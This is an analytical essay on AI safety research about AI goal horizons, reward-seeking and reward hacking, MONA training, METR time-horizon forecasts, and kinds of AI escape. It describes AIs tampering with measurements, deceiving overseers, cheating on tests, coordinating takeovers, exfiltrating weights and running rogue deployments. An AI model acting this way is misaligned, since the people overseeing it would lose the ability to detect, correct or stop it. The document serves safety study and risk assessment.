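Weeks later, the business finds out, perhaps because someone phones a few users or notices that hardly any of them came back. It labels the incidents as examples of what not to do and trains the AI on them. The AI might learn not to tamper with the measurements. But it would score just as well if it learned not to tamper in any way the business would *ever* discover, and to follow that rule it has to think about what people will find out next month or next year. In that case, the business has accidentally lengthened the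 AI's goal horizon. Each time the business catches a longer deception and trains against it, it may lengthen the horizon again, until the only deceptions left are those people can't correct because the AI has already taken control from them.

This could happen even if no individual system changed its aims. Suppose there are 100 versions of the AI (the numbers here are invented). Ninety tamper whenever they would benefit within the hour, five tamper only when nobody will ever find out, and five never tamper. In each round of late checks, the business catches and discards 80% of the remaining short-sighted tamperers. After three rounds, on average fewer than one of the 90 is left, along with all ten of the others. The business now sees almost no tampering, but nearly half of the surviving versions would tamper if they could get away with it for good.

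Christiano estimated a 40% chance that tampering would become a serious problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods, though he called this a wild guess. He thought small cases of tampering would be useful because researchers could practise on them.

One reply in the discussion was that businesses would have to ignore the problem Christiano described. A power station can pass the cost of its carbon emissions on to everyone else, but a company with a deceitful AI will lose money itself, as it would with a deceitful accountant. Companies spend a lot to avoid such losses. Hiding tampering almost perfectly is also very hard, even for a superhuman AI, so some cases would come to light and alarm people.

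This is a good reason to expect companies to react, but it doesn't show that they will react in the right way. A company that discovers accounting fraud by its AI has a strong incentive to stop the fraud, and the easiest method may be to train against the examples it found. Another commenter compared this to overusing antibiotics, which cures patients now but leaves resistant bacteria behind. Christiano expected that an easy technical solution would probably be adopted. Without one, he expected strong pressure to train away the visible problem, and he expected the work to go to whichever teams were most willing to do it.

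Barak suggested dividing the work instead. One AI would write the code, another would look for bugs, and people would judge each feature by a simple measure, such as how much faster it made the website. No AI would have the job of keeping the managers happy for years. Christiano liked the idea and was fairly optimistic about it, but he worried about a wide gap in expertise between the AIs and the people supervising them. He compared it to people who know nothing about software supervising senior engineers who are building Amazon. The engineers care only about looking good today. They could argue about each other's work all day, and the supervisors couldn't tell who was right. In real companies, people come to trust experts over many years, but these engineers would have no interest in earning that trust.

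### Taking power within one task

In the simple model of an agent that weighs its job against a bid for power, a short goal horizon protects people only if gaining power takes longer than that horizon. For an AI trained by reinforcement learning, the relevant unit for measuring the horizon is the episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. An episode can be shorter than a conversation, for example if the AI gets a separate reward for checking its own work. It can also cover many conversations, if the developer gives one reward for everything the AI did in them.

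Mallen thinks an AI that gets its reward after building a single piece of training software is unlikely to disempower humanity, because it wouldn't have time. But if an AI treats its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover could be a workable way to get a high reward.

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of its factories for a year and will reward it according to the profit in the accounts on 31 December. The AI doesn't care what happens after that day. It could get a high reward by running the factories well, or by gaining control of the accounts and stopping anyone from correcting them. If gaining that much control took three weeks, the AI could start in November and finish before its reward was decided.

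How long a takeover would take depends partly on how much control people have already given to AI systems. An AI that can order parts, move money and give instructions to other systems has fewer steps left than one that starts as a chatbot. The time also depends on how fast the AI can work. MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. But concrete would still take days to set, and voters and generals would still need time to change their minds.

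An AI with short-term aims would have no reason to hold on to power once its task was over. People might then regain control, unless the AI had killed them or destroyed what they needed to do so. But the next AI to start a task might keep the same arrangement in place for its own reward, and so might the one after that. A series of such systems could keep people powerless for a long time even if no single system planned to.

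### Whether scheming pays only within the rewarded period

Training may limit how far ahead an AI looks. In a discussion with Steven Byrnes, another researcher argued that every reward depends on what the AI did over some limited period, *T*, which is currently short. If an AI secretly gathers power and the benefits arrive after *T*, no reward reinforces the behaviour. So training should make an AI want to gain power secretly only if the benefits arrive within *T*.

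A third commenter expected *T* to grow to a year or even ten years, because the most valuable work depends on long memory and is hard to split into small pieces. The argument would still hold, but it would offer little comfort, since a lot can happen in ten years.

Byrnes doubts that *T* sets the limit. His ten-year-old child has a thirty-year career plan, and the child can't have learned to make such plans by completing one and being rewarded for it. People can imagine a distant outcome, find it attractive now and start working toward it. Byrnes was describing a future kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, and he made weaker claims about language models.

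He also compared an AI to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then sincerely wants to climb the highest mountain in the world, though the child can't. An AI that gets away with small violations during training might come to want a much bigger one, such as copying itself onto the internet. This seems possible but not inevitable, since many children who enjoy climbing never want to climb a high mountain.

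### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers could try to keep an AI's aims short deliberately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, what strengthens an action is its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

*G<sub>t</sub>* = *r<sub>t</sub>* + γ*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and γ is the discount rate. Because later rewards count toward earlier actions, the AI can learn to take actions that bring reward only many steps later.

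This is useful, but it also teaches the AI to take early steps that mislead its supervisors later. Suppose an AI writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program, and its only reward, given at the end, is one point for each test the program passes. With γ = 1, the return on writing thorough tests is 7, because the program fails three of them, while the return on writing feeble tests is 10. Training therefore teaches the AI to write feeble tests.

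Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) breaks this link by no longer counting later rewards toward earlier steps. Instead, a judge scores each step as it happens, based on how useful it seems for the rest of the project. A competent judge might give the feeble tests 2 and the thorough ones 8. The AI can no longer gain by writing feeble tests, even though they would make its next step easier. The AI is "myopic", meaning short-sighted, but it can still contribute to a long project because the judge looks ahead.

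A commenter on Soares's post described a similar setup for a six-month project, in which a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how well it seems to serve the project's goal. The AI might come to want good hourly ratings and have much less reason to care how the project turned out. Work that earned good ratings would sometimes not be best for the project. The commenter thought this would tend to make the AI less dangerous and needn't make it much less useful, since waiting six months for each reward would be very expensive anyway.

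Relying on a judge also creates weaknesses. If the judge can't see why a strange-looking step would help later, the step gets a low score, so the AI can't learn strategies far beyond the judge's understanding. Companies racing each other may not accept that limit. The AI can also still raise its score by fooling the judge about the current step. Byrnes warns that a method that should produce only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones too.

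Redwood Research suggests a way to recover some of the lost performance. After training an AI to care only about the return on its current action, the developer could turn the approval scores off and tell the AI that each step's return now equals the final reward. The AI would then get the highest return at each step by working toward a good final result. It would normally perform as well as an AI that cared about the whole episode, but it could hardly take over the world with a single action. This assumes that training produces an AI that cares only about the return on its current action. Mallen says MONA makes that aim more likely than caring about the whole episode, but could also produce a mix of other drives.

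### Systems that seek reward or selection

Mallen calls an AI a fitness-seeker if it aims for whatever gets its behaviour reinforced or selected. An AI that cares only about its current action is one kind. The most familiar kind aims for a high reward for the episode, and another aims to be the model the company keeps using.

An AI might repair a payroll program in 200 steps and get one score at the end. If it wants reward for the episode, it will use all 200 steps to raise that score, and it would change the score directly if it found a way. If it cares only about the reward credited to each action, it will behave the same way as long as all the steps share one score. But if the developer scores the steps separately, it may take a shortcut in one step that causes problems in the next. If it wants to stay in use, it will accept a lower score whenever a perfect one might make people suspicious.

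Mallen's reason for expecting such systems is that a single simple aim works in every training task. An AI with a secret long-term goal also does well in training, but only by continually reasoning that good behaviour serves that goal for now. This extra reasoning is unnecessary in training, so it may disappear and leave an AI that simply wants to do well. This suggests that training would more readily produce an AI with short-term aims than one with a secret long-term goal, though Mallen is far from certain that it will produce either.

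The three kinds of fitness-seeker differ in how easily they could take over and how easily people could spot them:

| What the AI wants | When a takeover could serve that aim | How it might give itself away |
|---|---|---|
| A high return on its current action | Almost never by itself, since one action is too little; many actions would have to cooperate | It may look the same as an AI that wants reward for the episode |
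| A high reward for the episode | When the episode is long enough, or when episodes cooperate | It takes an honest offer of free reward |
| To stay in use | When it can win for certain, since nobody could then replace it | It probably won't, because it avoids notice |

In the honest offer, developers put the AI on an isolated computer, give it full control over its own training there, and tell it the truth about the situation. An AI that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers will then want to change it, while an AI that wants to stay in use should decline. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and it has good reason not to, because developers often test models by deceiving them.

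A company that catches its AI taking free reward can use the AI anyway, train the behaviour away, or lose time to its competitors. Training it away may teach the AI to doubt the next offer, or favour an AI that wants to stay in use. This is much like Christiano's coding example, in which the company removes the short-sighted misbehaviour it can see and is left with a more patient AI. In Mallen's version, however, the company knows it has a problem and goes ahead because the AI's work is so valuable.

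An AI that wants to stay in use starts with medium-term goals. It may care about this round of selection or the length of its deployment, but not about the next century. Mallen expects its goals to become longer-term. Once the company has deployed the AI and stopped training it, the AI has little left to gain soon, so even a slight interest in its later influence may start to guide its decisions. Also, an AI that reflects on a mix of short-term and long-term aims may end up with the long-term ones, because an aim like "get reward now" gives it no reason to preserve that aim for tomorrow. Mallen acknowledges that this is speculative, and nobody has observed it in a system capable of taking over.

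### Copies without a common goal

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model that secretly wants to fill the world with paperclips. The copies all want the same thing, so any of them would sacrifice itself for the others. Now suppose the model instead wants reward for the current episode. The copies have identical weights, but each wants its own reward, much as employees on identical contracts each want their own bonus. An AI that cares only about its current action has no reason to help even itself at the next step.

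This makes a joint takeover harder in two ways. First, a copy could hold back, let the others risk getting caught, and hope to share the rewards. If every copy reasons this way, none of them will act. Second, whichever copies end up in control of the rewards have no selfish reason to share them with the copies that helped. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift into town, but once in town has nothing to gain by paying, so a driver who foresees this will leave the traveller in the desert.

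Mallen does not find these problems very reassuring. An AI in full control of the reward system could give every copy the maximum reward while giving up almost nothing itself. Even slight concern for one another, or a rough tendency to accept deals that benefit everyone, might be enough to make the copies cooperate. Some training methods might make cooperation less likely. If the developer scores an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task, an AI could come to want the others to fail, which would make it a poor ally.

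The copies may not need to cooperate. Christiano pointed out that many AI systems could each succeed at a separate short-term task by undermining the people who check their work. Suppose the AI that runs a port hides accidents, the AI that audits the port hides its own mistakes, and the AI that guards the network hides break-ins. None of them aims to control anything for long. But people who rely on these systems to find out what is happening would struggle to fix the problems, and the other AIs they asked for help might have similar reasons to mislead them.

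### Evidence that training produces reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, and Meinke (2026) uses examples to separate them in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A well-known AI in a boat-racing game earned points by driving in circles. That was reward hacking, because its designers didn't intend it, but it wasn't reward-seeking, because the AI had no idea what a reward was. Another AI might see that it could cheat on a coding test, work out that the grader would probably notice, and write honest code. That is reward-seeking without hacking, and the result looks exactly like good behaviour.

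Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* cites evidence that current models routinely cheat to score well, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into their code or by playing down problems in their work. The essay describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Cheating alone doesn't show what a model is aiming for, because the model might have learned each trick as a separate habit.

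*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for the aim behind a model's behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of made-up documents. According to one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders preferred. They then gave the copies coding jobs that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

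If a model doesn't care what the grader rewards, a copy that has learned that the grader rewards finishing should break the promise about as often as a copy that has learned that it rewards honesty. For an early version of the model, the first copy broke it 40% of the time and the second 24%. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over training.

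The late version was already dishonest before it read any documents, breaking its promise nearly 87% of the time. It became honest when the documents led it to think the grader wanted honesty, even though OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite.

The researchers trained the beliefs into the models because a model may disbelieve what it reads in a prompt, or think it is a test. When they stated a grader's preference openly, some models called it a trap and sided with the user or with OpenAI's leaders. The researchers also tried harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their behaviour changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

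Training a model to cheat made the effect much stronger. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The amount or kind of training may matter, but we can't tell which from one positive and one negative result.

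*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation in a simplified mathematical model, where more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training attempts. If they are all at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has 1,000 chances to earn reward. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each specialized trick has only ten chances, but working out what the grader wants can help in all 1,000. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore outcompete these tricks even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. Developers want varied training because it makes models more useful, so if real training works like this, the pressure toward reward-seeking will not be easy to avoid.

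In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij and colleagues turn such arguments into measurable quantities. Their framework describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it on several models and training methods.

None of these experiments measures how far into the future a model's goals extend. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. An AI that cares only about today's score could give the same results as one that behaves well today so that nobody will change it for the next ten years.

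That difference matters a great deal for Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, which tentatively proposes deliberately encouraging a mild form of reward-seeking. If flawed training is going to produce some bad motive anyway, developers could try to make it a fairly harmless one, as a spillway carries floodwater safely past a dam. An AI that just wants a good score today may well be safer than one that wants power for decades, but only while it can't take control before the score comes in and has no good way to work with other copies of itself.

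## How far ahead present systems can plan

An AI with short-term aims could take control during a single task only if it could carry out a long enough plan before the task ended. In 2023 people could dismiss this possibility, because chatbots failed at almost any long project. By late 2026 the leading systems often complete software projects that would take a skilled person several days, so they can plan long-term if a week counts as long-term. There is much less evidence about projects that would take a person months, and the systems do worse at work that depends on judgement. These results also don't show how far ahead the systems' own goals reach.

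### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

The most widely used measure is METR's 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

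METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

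An eight-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works unaided. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

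Horizons have grown about twentyfold in a year and a half:

| Model | When the figure appeared | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

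The newest figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Even people who study these trends closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and put only a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours. In March, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

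### How far to trust the numbers

The figures for individual models are rough. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't already do. Many of the human completion times were also guesses. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but long tasks are expensive to write and time.

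The trend is more reliable than the figures for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the rate of growth.

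But equal multiples of human time do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this is a reason to discount some of the earlier growth more than the recent growth.

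The bigger uncertainty is how well the tasks represent other work. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the result. The people METR timed were also new to the project, and someone who knew the code would often have been faster. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

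Results from ordinary work are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on converting a general ability score into a METR-style horizon, which may exaggerate the gap, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

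METR's tasks also have no opponent who reacts to what the AI does. An AI that tried to take power would face people and other AI systems trying to catch it, and a week of work against them could be much harder than a week of programming. But it might meet little resistance if its operators trusted it and rarely checked what it did.

### Half-lives and repeated attempts

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for tasks longer than an AI's horizon. Suppose the AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, measured in human working time. If its 50% horizon is *h* hours, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

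*P* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

An AI with a horizon of 24 hours completes a 24-hour task half the time and a 48-hour task a quarter of the time. A 240-hour task is ten half-lives long, so the AI completes it about once in 1,000 tries (2<sup>−10</sup> = 1/1,024). It succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 21 minutes or less.

A developer can run many copies of a model, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of success is less safe than it sounds. If 1,000 copies each try the 240-hour task, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 62%. A single copy's chance of success also rises quickly as the horizon grows, to one in 32 with a 48-hour horizon and more than one in six with a 96-hour horizon.

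The 62% estimate is too high for anything people would want to stop, because failed attempts may be detected. Suppose each failure has a 1% chance of alerting the developer, who then shuts down every copy. If the copies act one after another, the chance that one succeeds before the developer is alerted is only about 9%.

Failures are also correlated, because the copies have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Using different companies' models might not help much, since in *Humanity's First Exam* they often failed the same version of a question. Running 1,000 copies of an AI therefore doesn't help with a task it can never do, but a single attempt may be enough for a task it can do. An average success rate of 1 in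 1,000 can come from a few long tasks that the AI completes every time.

The model is too pessimistic about AI that can learn from its errors. Suppose the 240-hour task consists of ten 24-hour stages, each with an even chance of success. An AI that must start again after any mistake needs about 1,000 attempts at the whole task. If it can detect a failed stage, restore the earlier state and retry only that stage, it needs about 20 stage attempts. Programmers already work this way, but someone who fails to deceive a government usually can't undo the attempt and try again.

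The chance of a fatal mistake may not be constant either. It could rise if small errors build up unnoticed, or fall once the AI is past the difficult early stage of a project. The half-life model is therefore best for rough comparisons, but it shows why people should not treat the 50% horizon as a limit on what an AI can do, especially where one success would be enough to cause a disaster.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

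It also matters what an AI does when it fails. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, asks whether failing models consistently pursue a wrong result or just behave erratically. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 100 times and the right answer is A. If it picks C every time, its mistake comes from bias. If it wanders between B, C and D, much of its error comes from variance. The study uses the standard formula

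error = bias² + variance

and defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means that all the error is consistent, and a score of 1 means that it is all inconsistent.

The researchers tested leading models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or taking actions, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even after the researchers accounted for task difficulty. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but were about as incoherent or more so on hard tasks.

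In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. The larger networks' steps were more accurate on average, but the networks still didn't reach the lowest point reliably.

The study concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be reassuring about scheming, because an AI that keeps changing its mind can hardly carry out a secret plan for years. But the reassurance is limited, partly because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount. In an invented example, a small model has squared bias of 0.30 and variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.01 and 0.03. The larger model's incoherence is 75%,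 against 25% for the small one, yet it makes only a tenth of the error and varies less from one attempt to the next, so it would be much better at carrying out a plan.

The tests also measure mistakes on tasks that developers set, and a model's mistakes in chemistry are weak evidence about its aims. A thief may make different mistakes each time he takes a quiz and still steal at every opportunity. To learn whether a model has a consistent harmful aim, researchers would have to give it chances to pursue one and see whether it did. Harm can also occur without a plan, as when an industrial accident kills many people.

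The finding about long reasoning is still evidence against one fear, that today's models could follow a hidden plan through weeks of work without making a mistake. But customers want the same good result every time, so developers have strong commercial reasons to make their models more consistent.

### Engineering skill and research judgement

A long plan also requires deciding what is worth doing, and AI seems weaker at this than at carrying out the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in METR's November update that test this ability. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has helped less here because no computer can quickly check whether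 a new research direction is good.

Faisal reports that OpenAI has found the same gap in its own data. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. These results give only a rough idea of how far behind AI is, because METR's staff scored the designs themselves and designing a useful test is hard for people too.

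Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, nevertheless expect AI to overtake human researchers soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, the most confident of them gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

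The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 was less than 4%.

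This estimate and the poor results on judgement tasks can both be right. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a laboratory can use AI to speed this up while people still choose the ideas. But the forecast also requires AI to choose the ideas. When Lifland and colleagues adjust their model to fit METR's estimate, it typically implies that AI already had the research judgement of an average researcher in September 2026. The results on METR's judgement tasks are a reason to doubt that, though METR tested public models and companies may have stronger ones.

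The forecasters' simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but some of these rely on employees' reports of how much AI helps them, which may overstate it. The 2027 date is not settled. Poor judgement may also prove temporary, because all the evidence for it concerns models less than a year old.

### Inability as a safety argument

Companies already rely on such limits to argue that their AI is safe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later claims that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Inability matters most if misalignment has gone unnoticed, because a model that can't carry out a harmful plan doesn't need to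 be stopped.

Outsiders can check such claims only as far as the company lets them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing.

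A similar argument about AI research is already becoming harder to defend. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Nobody knows how far ahead an AI would have to plan to take over, so nobody knows how long an inability to plan that far can keep people safe. Forecasters have the same trouble with much simpler milestones. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what time horizon would let an AI replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

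The half-life model at least allows a rough calculation. Suppose the best horizon is now 40 hours, and that it will double every 3.6 months, as it has recently, or every seven months, as it did over the longer period. The table shows how many months from November 2026 an AI would take to reach a 1% or a 50% chance of completing a plan of a given length:

| Human working time the plan requires | 1% chance of success | 50% chance of success |
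|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks (160 hours) | already reached | 7 to 14 months |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 10 to 20 months | 20 to 40 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 22 to 44 months | 32 to 63 months |

The 1% column matters more for safety, because few people would accept a 1% chance of losing control of the future. On these assumptions, we could rely on AI systems being unable to carry out a plan that takes one person-year only until some time between September 2027 and the summer of 2028. For a plan that takes ten person-years, we could rely on this until some time between late 2028 and the middle of 2030.

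If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than the starting figure, each date comes only about four months later at the faster rate. Even if horizons on real work are 33 times shorter, the delay is about 18 months, provided they grow as fast as METR's. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, and if that continues, AI's inability to complete long tasks could protect people for much longer. An alert opponent would also make success harder than the table suggests. But if AI speeds up AI research, horizons could grow faster than they have so far. And the table assumes that nobody has already done part of the work, for instance by giving the AI control of computers, money or factories.

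If abilities improve smoothly, regular testing would show roughly when the argument is about to fail. But Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. Testing also gets harder as tasks get longer, because someone has to write a month-long task and find people to attempt it. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for signs of long-task ability that are easier to measure. Scores on a simple test of adaptability, borrowed from developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. But their predictions had wide margins of error, and SWE-bench tasks are far shorter than a month.

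Once its models are capable enough, Anthropic will have to rely on its safeguards and on evidence that the models have no harmful aims. That evidence comes partly from tests, but models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, a possibility the August report lists as another limitation.

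## Whether an AI must escape to be dangerous

An AI that people have put in charge of something important may be able to threaten humanity without escaping. Many people think of escape as the moment when an AI becomes a threat, because a developer unsure of its model's goals can still try to keep the model on computers the developer controls, where people can stop it. However, "escape" covers several different events, some of which have already happened and done limited harm.

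### Kinds of escape

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical. Roughly, they differ like this:

| Kind | What the AI does | Do its weights leave the developer? | Can the developer still switch it off? |
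|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Gets into a computer system without permission | No | Yes |
| Breaking out | Acts outside the closed environment that should contain it | No | Yes, once someone notices |
| Full escape | Keeps running on computers where nobody responsible for it can stop it | Yes, unless they were already public | No |
| Insider infiltration | Works against an organisation from a trusted position inside it | No | Yes, if people know which system to stop |

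Only full escape normally requires exfiltrating the AI's weights. An agent acts by sending commands over a network, so it can break into a computer in another country while its weights stay in its developer's data centre. Weights can also be stolen without the AI escaping, since a thief may store them without running the model, and a thief who does run it can turn it off.

A rogue deployment of unauthorised agents can happen inside the developer's data centre. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes classifying AI catastrophes by whether they involve one. In *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, Redwood argues that a rogue deployment inside the company can be substantially worse than exfiltration, because the AI might have far more computing power there than on any machine it could steal. Such an AI has escaped in the broad sense, but its weights haven't moved,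 so a developer that watched only for weights leaving the data centre would miss it.

### The case that escape is necessary

While an AI runs on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, retrain it or monitor what it does. An AI trying to disempower humanity would have to evade these controls for as long as people might want to stop it, so it would need to run somewhere its developer couldn't reach. A large model would struggle to do that, because it needs expensive chips, and most of these are in data centres whose owners would probably notice an unauthorised model. If this is right, a developer that guards its models' weights well has much less to fear from a model with bad aims.

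Even people who doubt that companies would switch off a dangerous AI often treat escape as the turning point. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue and have repeatedly found reasons to dismiss signs that models were planning to steal their own weights. It adds that a smart AI would hide its intentions until it could escape, perhaps to a data centre in a rogue state or, as smaller copies, to stolen computers, and could already be running there by the time its operators noticed.

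An off switch prevents a catastrophe only if someone notices the danger, people decide to act in time, and the shutdown stops the harm. If each has an independent 90% chance of happening, all three happen about 73% of the time. The shutdown may also come after the AI has done something irreversible, however good the security is.

Retraining depends on watching too, because developers can correct only the behaviour they find, and correcting it may leave them with a more patient AI. Watching is therefore the most important of the three. Companies quickly tightened their security after agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

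The claim about hardware is true of the largest models. If each weight takes up one byte, a model with a trillion weights fills 1,000 gigabytes, too much for twelve data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sending that much data out at one megabyte a second would take over eleven days, which gives a developer time to notice. But a model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, needs only about 15 gigabytes, and a good home computer can run it. Scarce hardware therefore confines the most capable models most, and those are the ones people have most reason to worry about. How long that lasts depends on how quickly small models gain abilities that only large ones have now.

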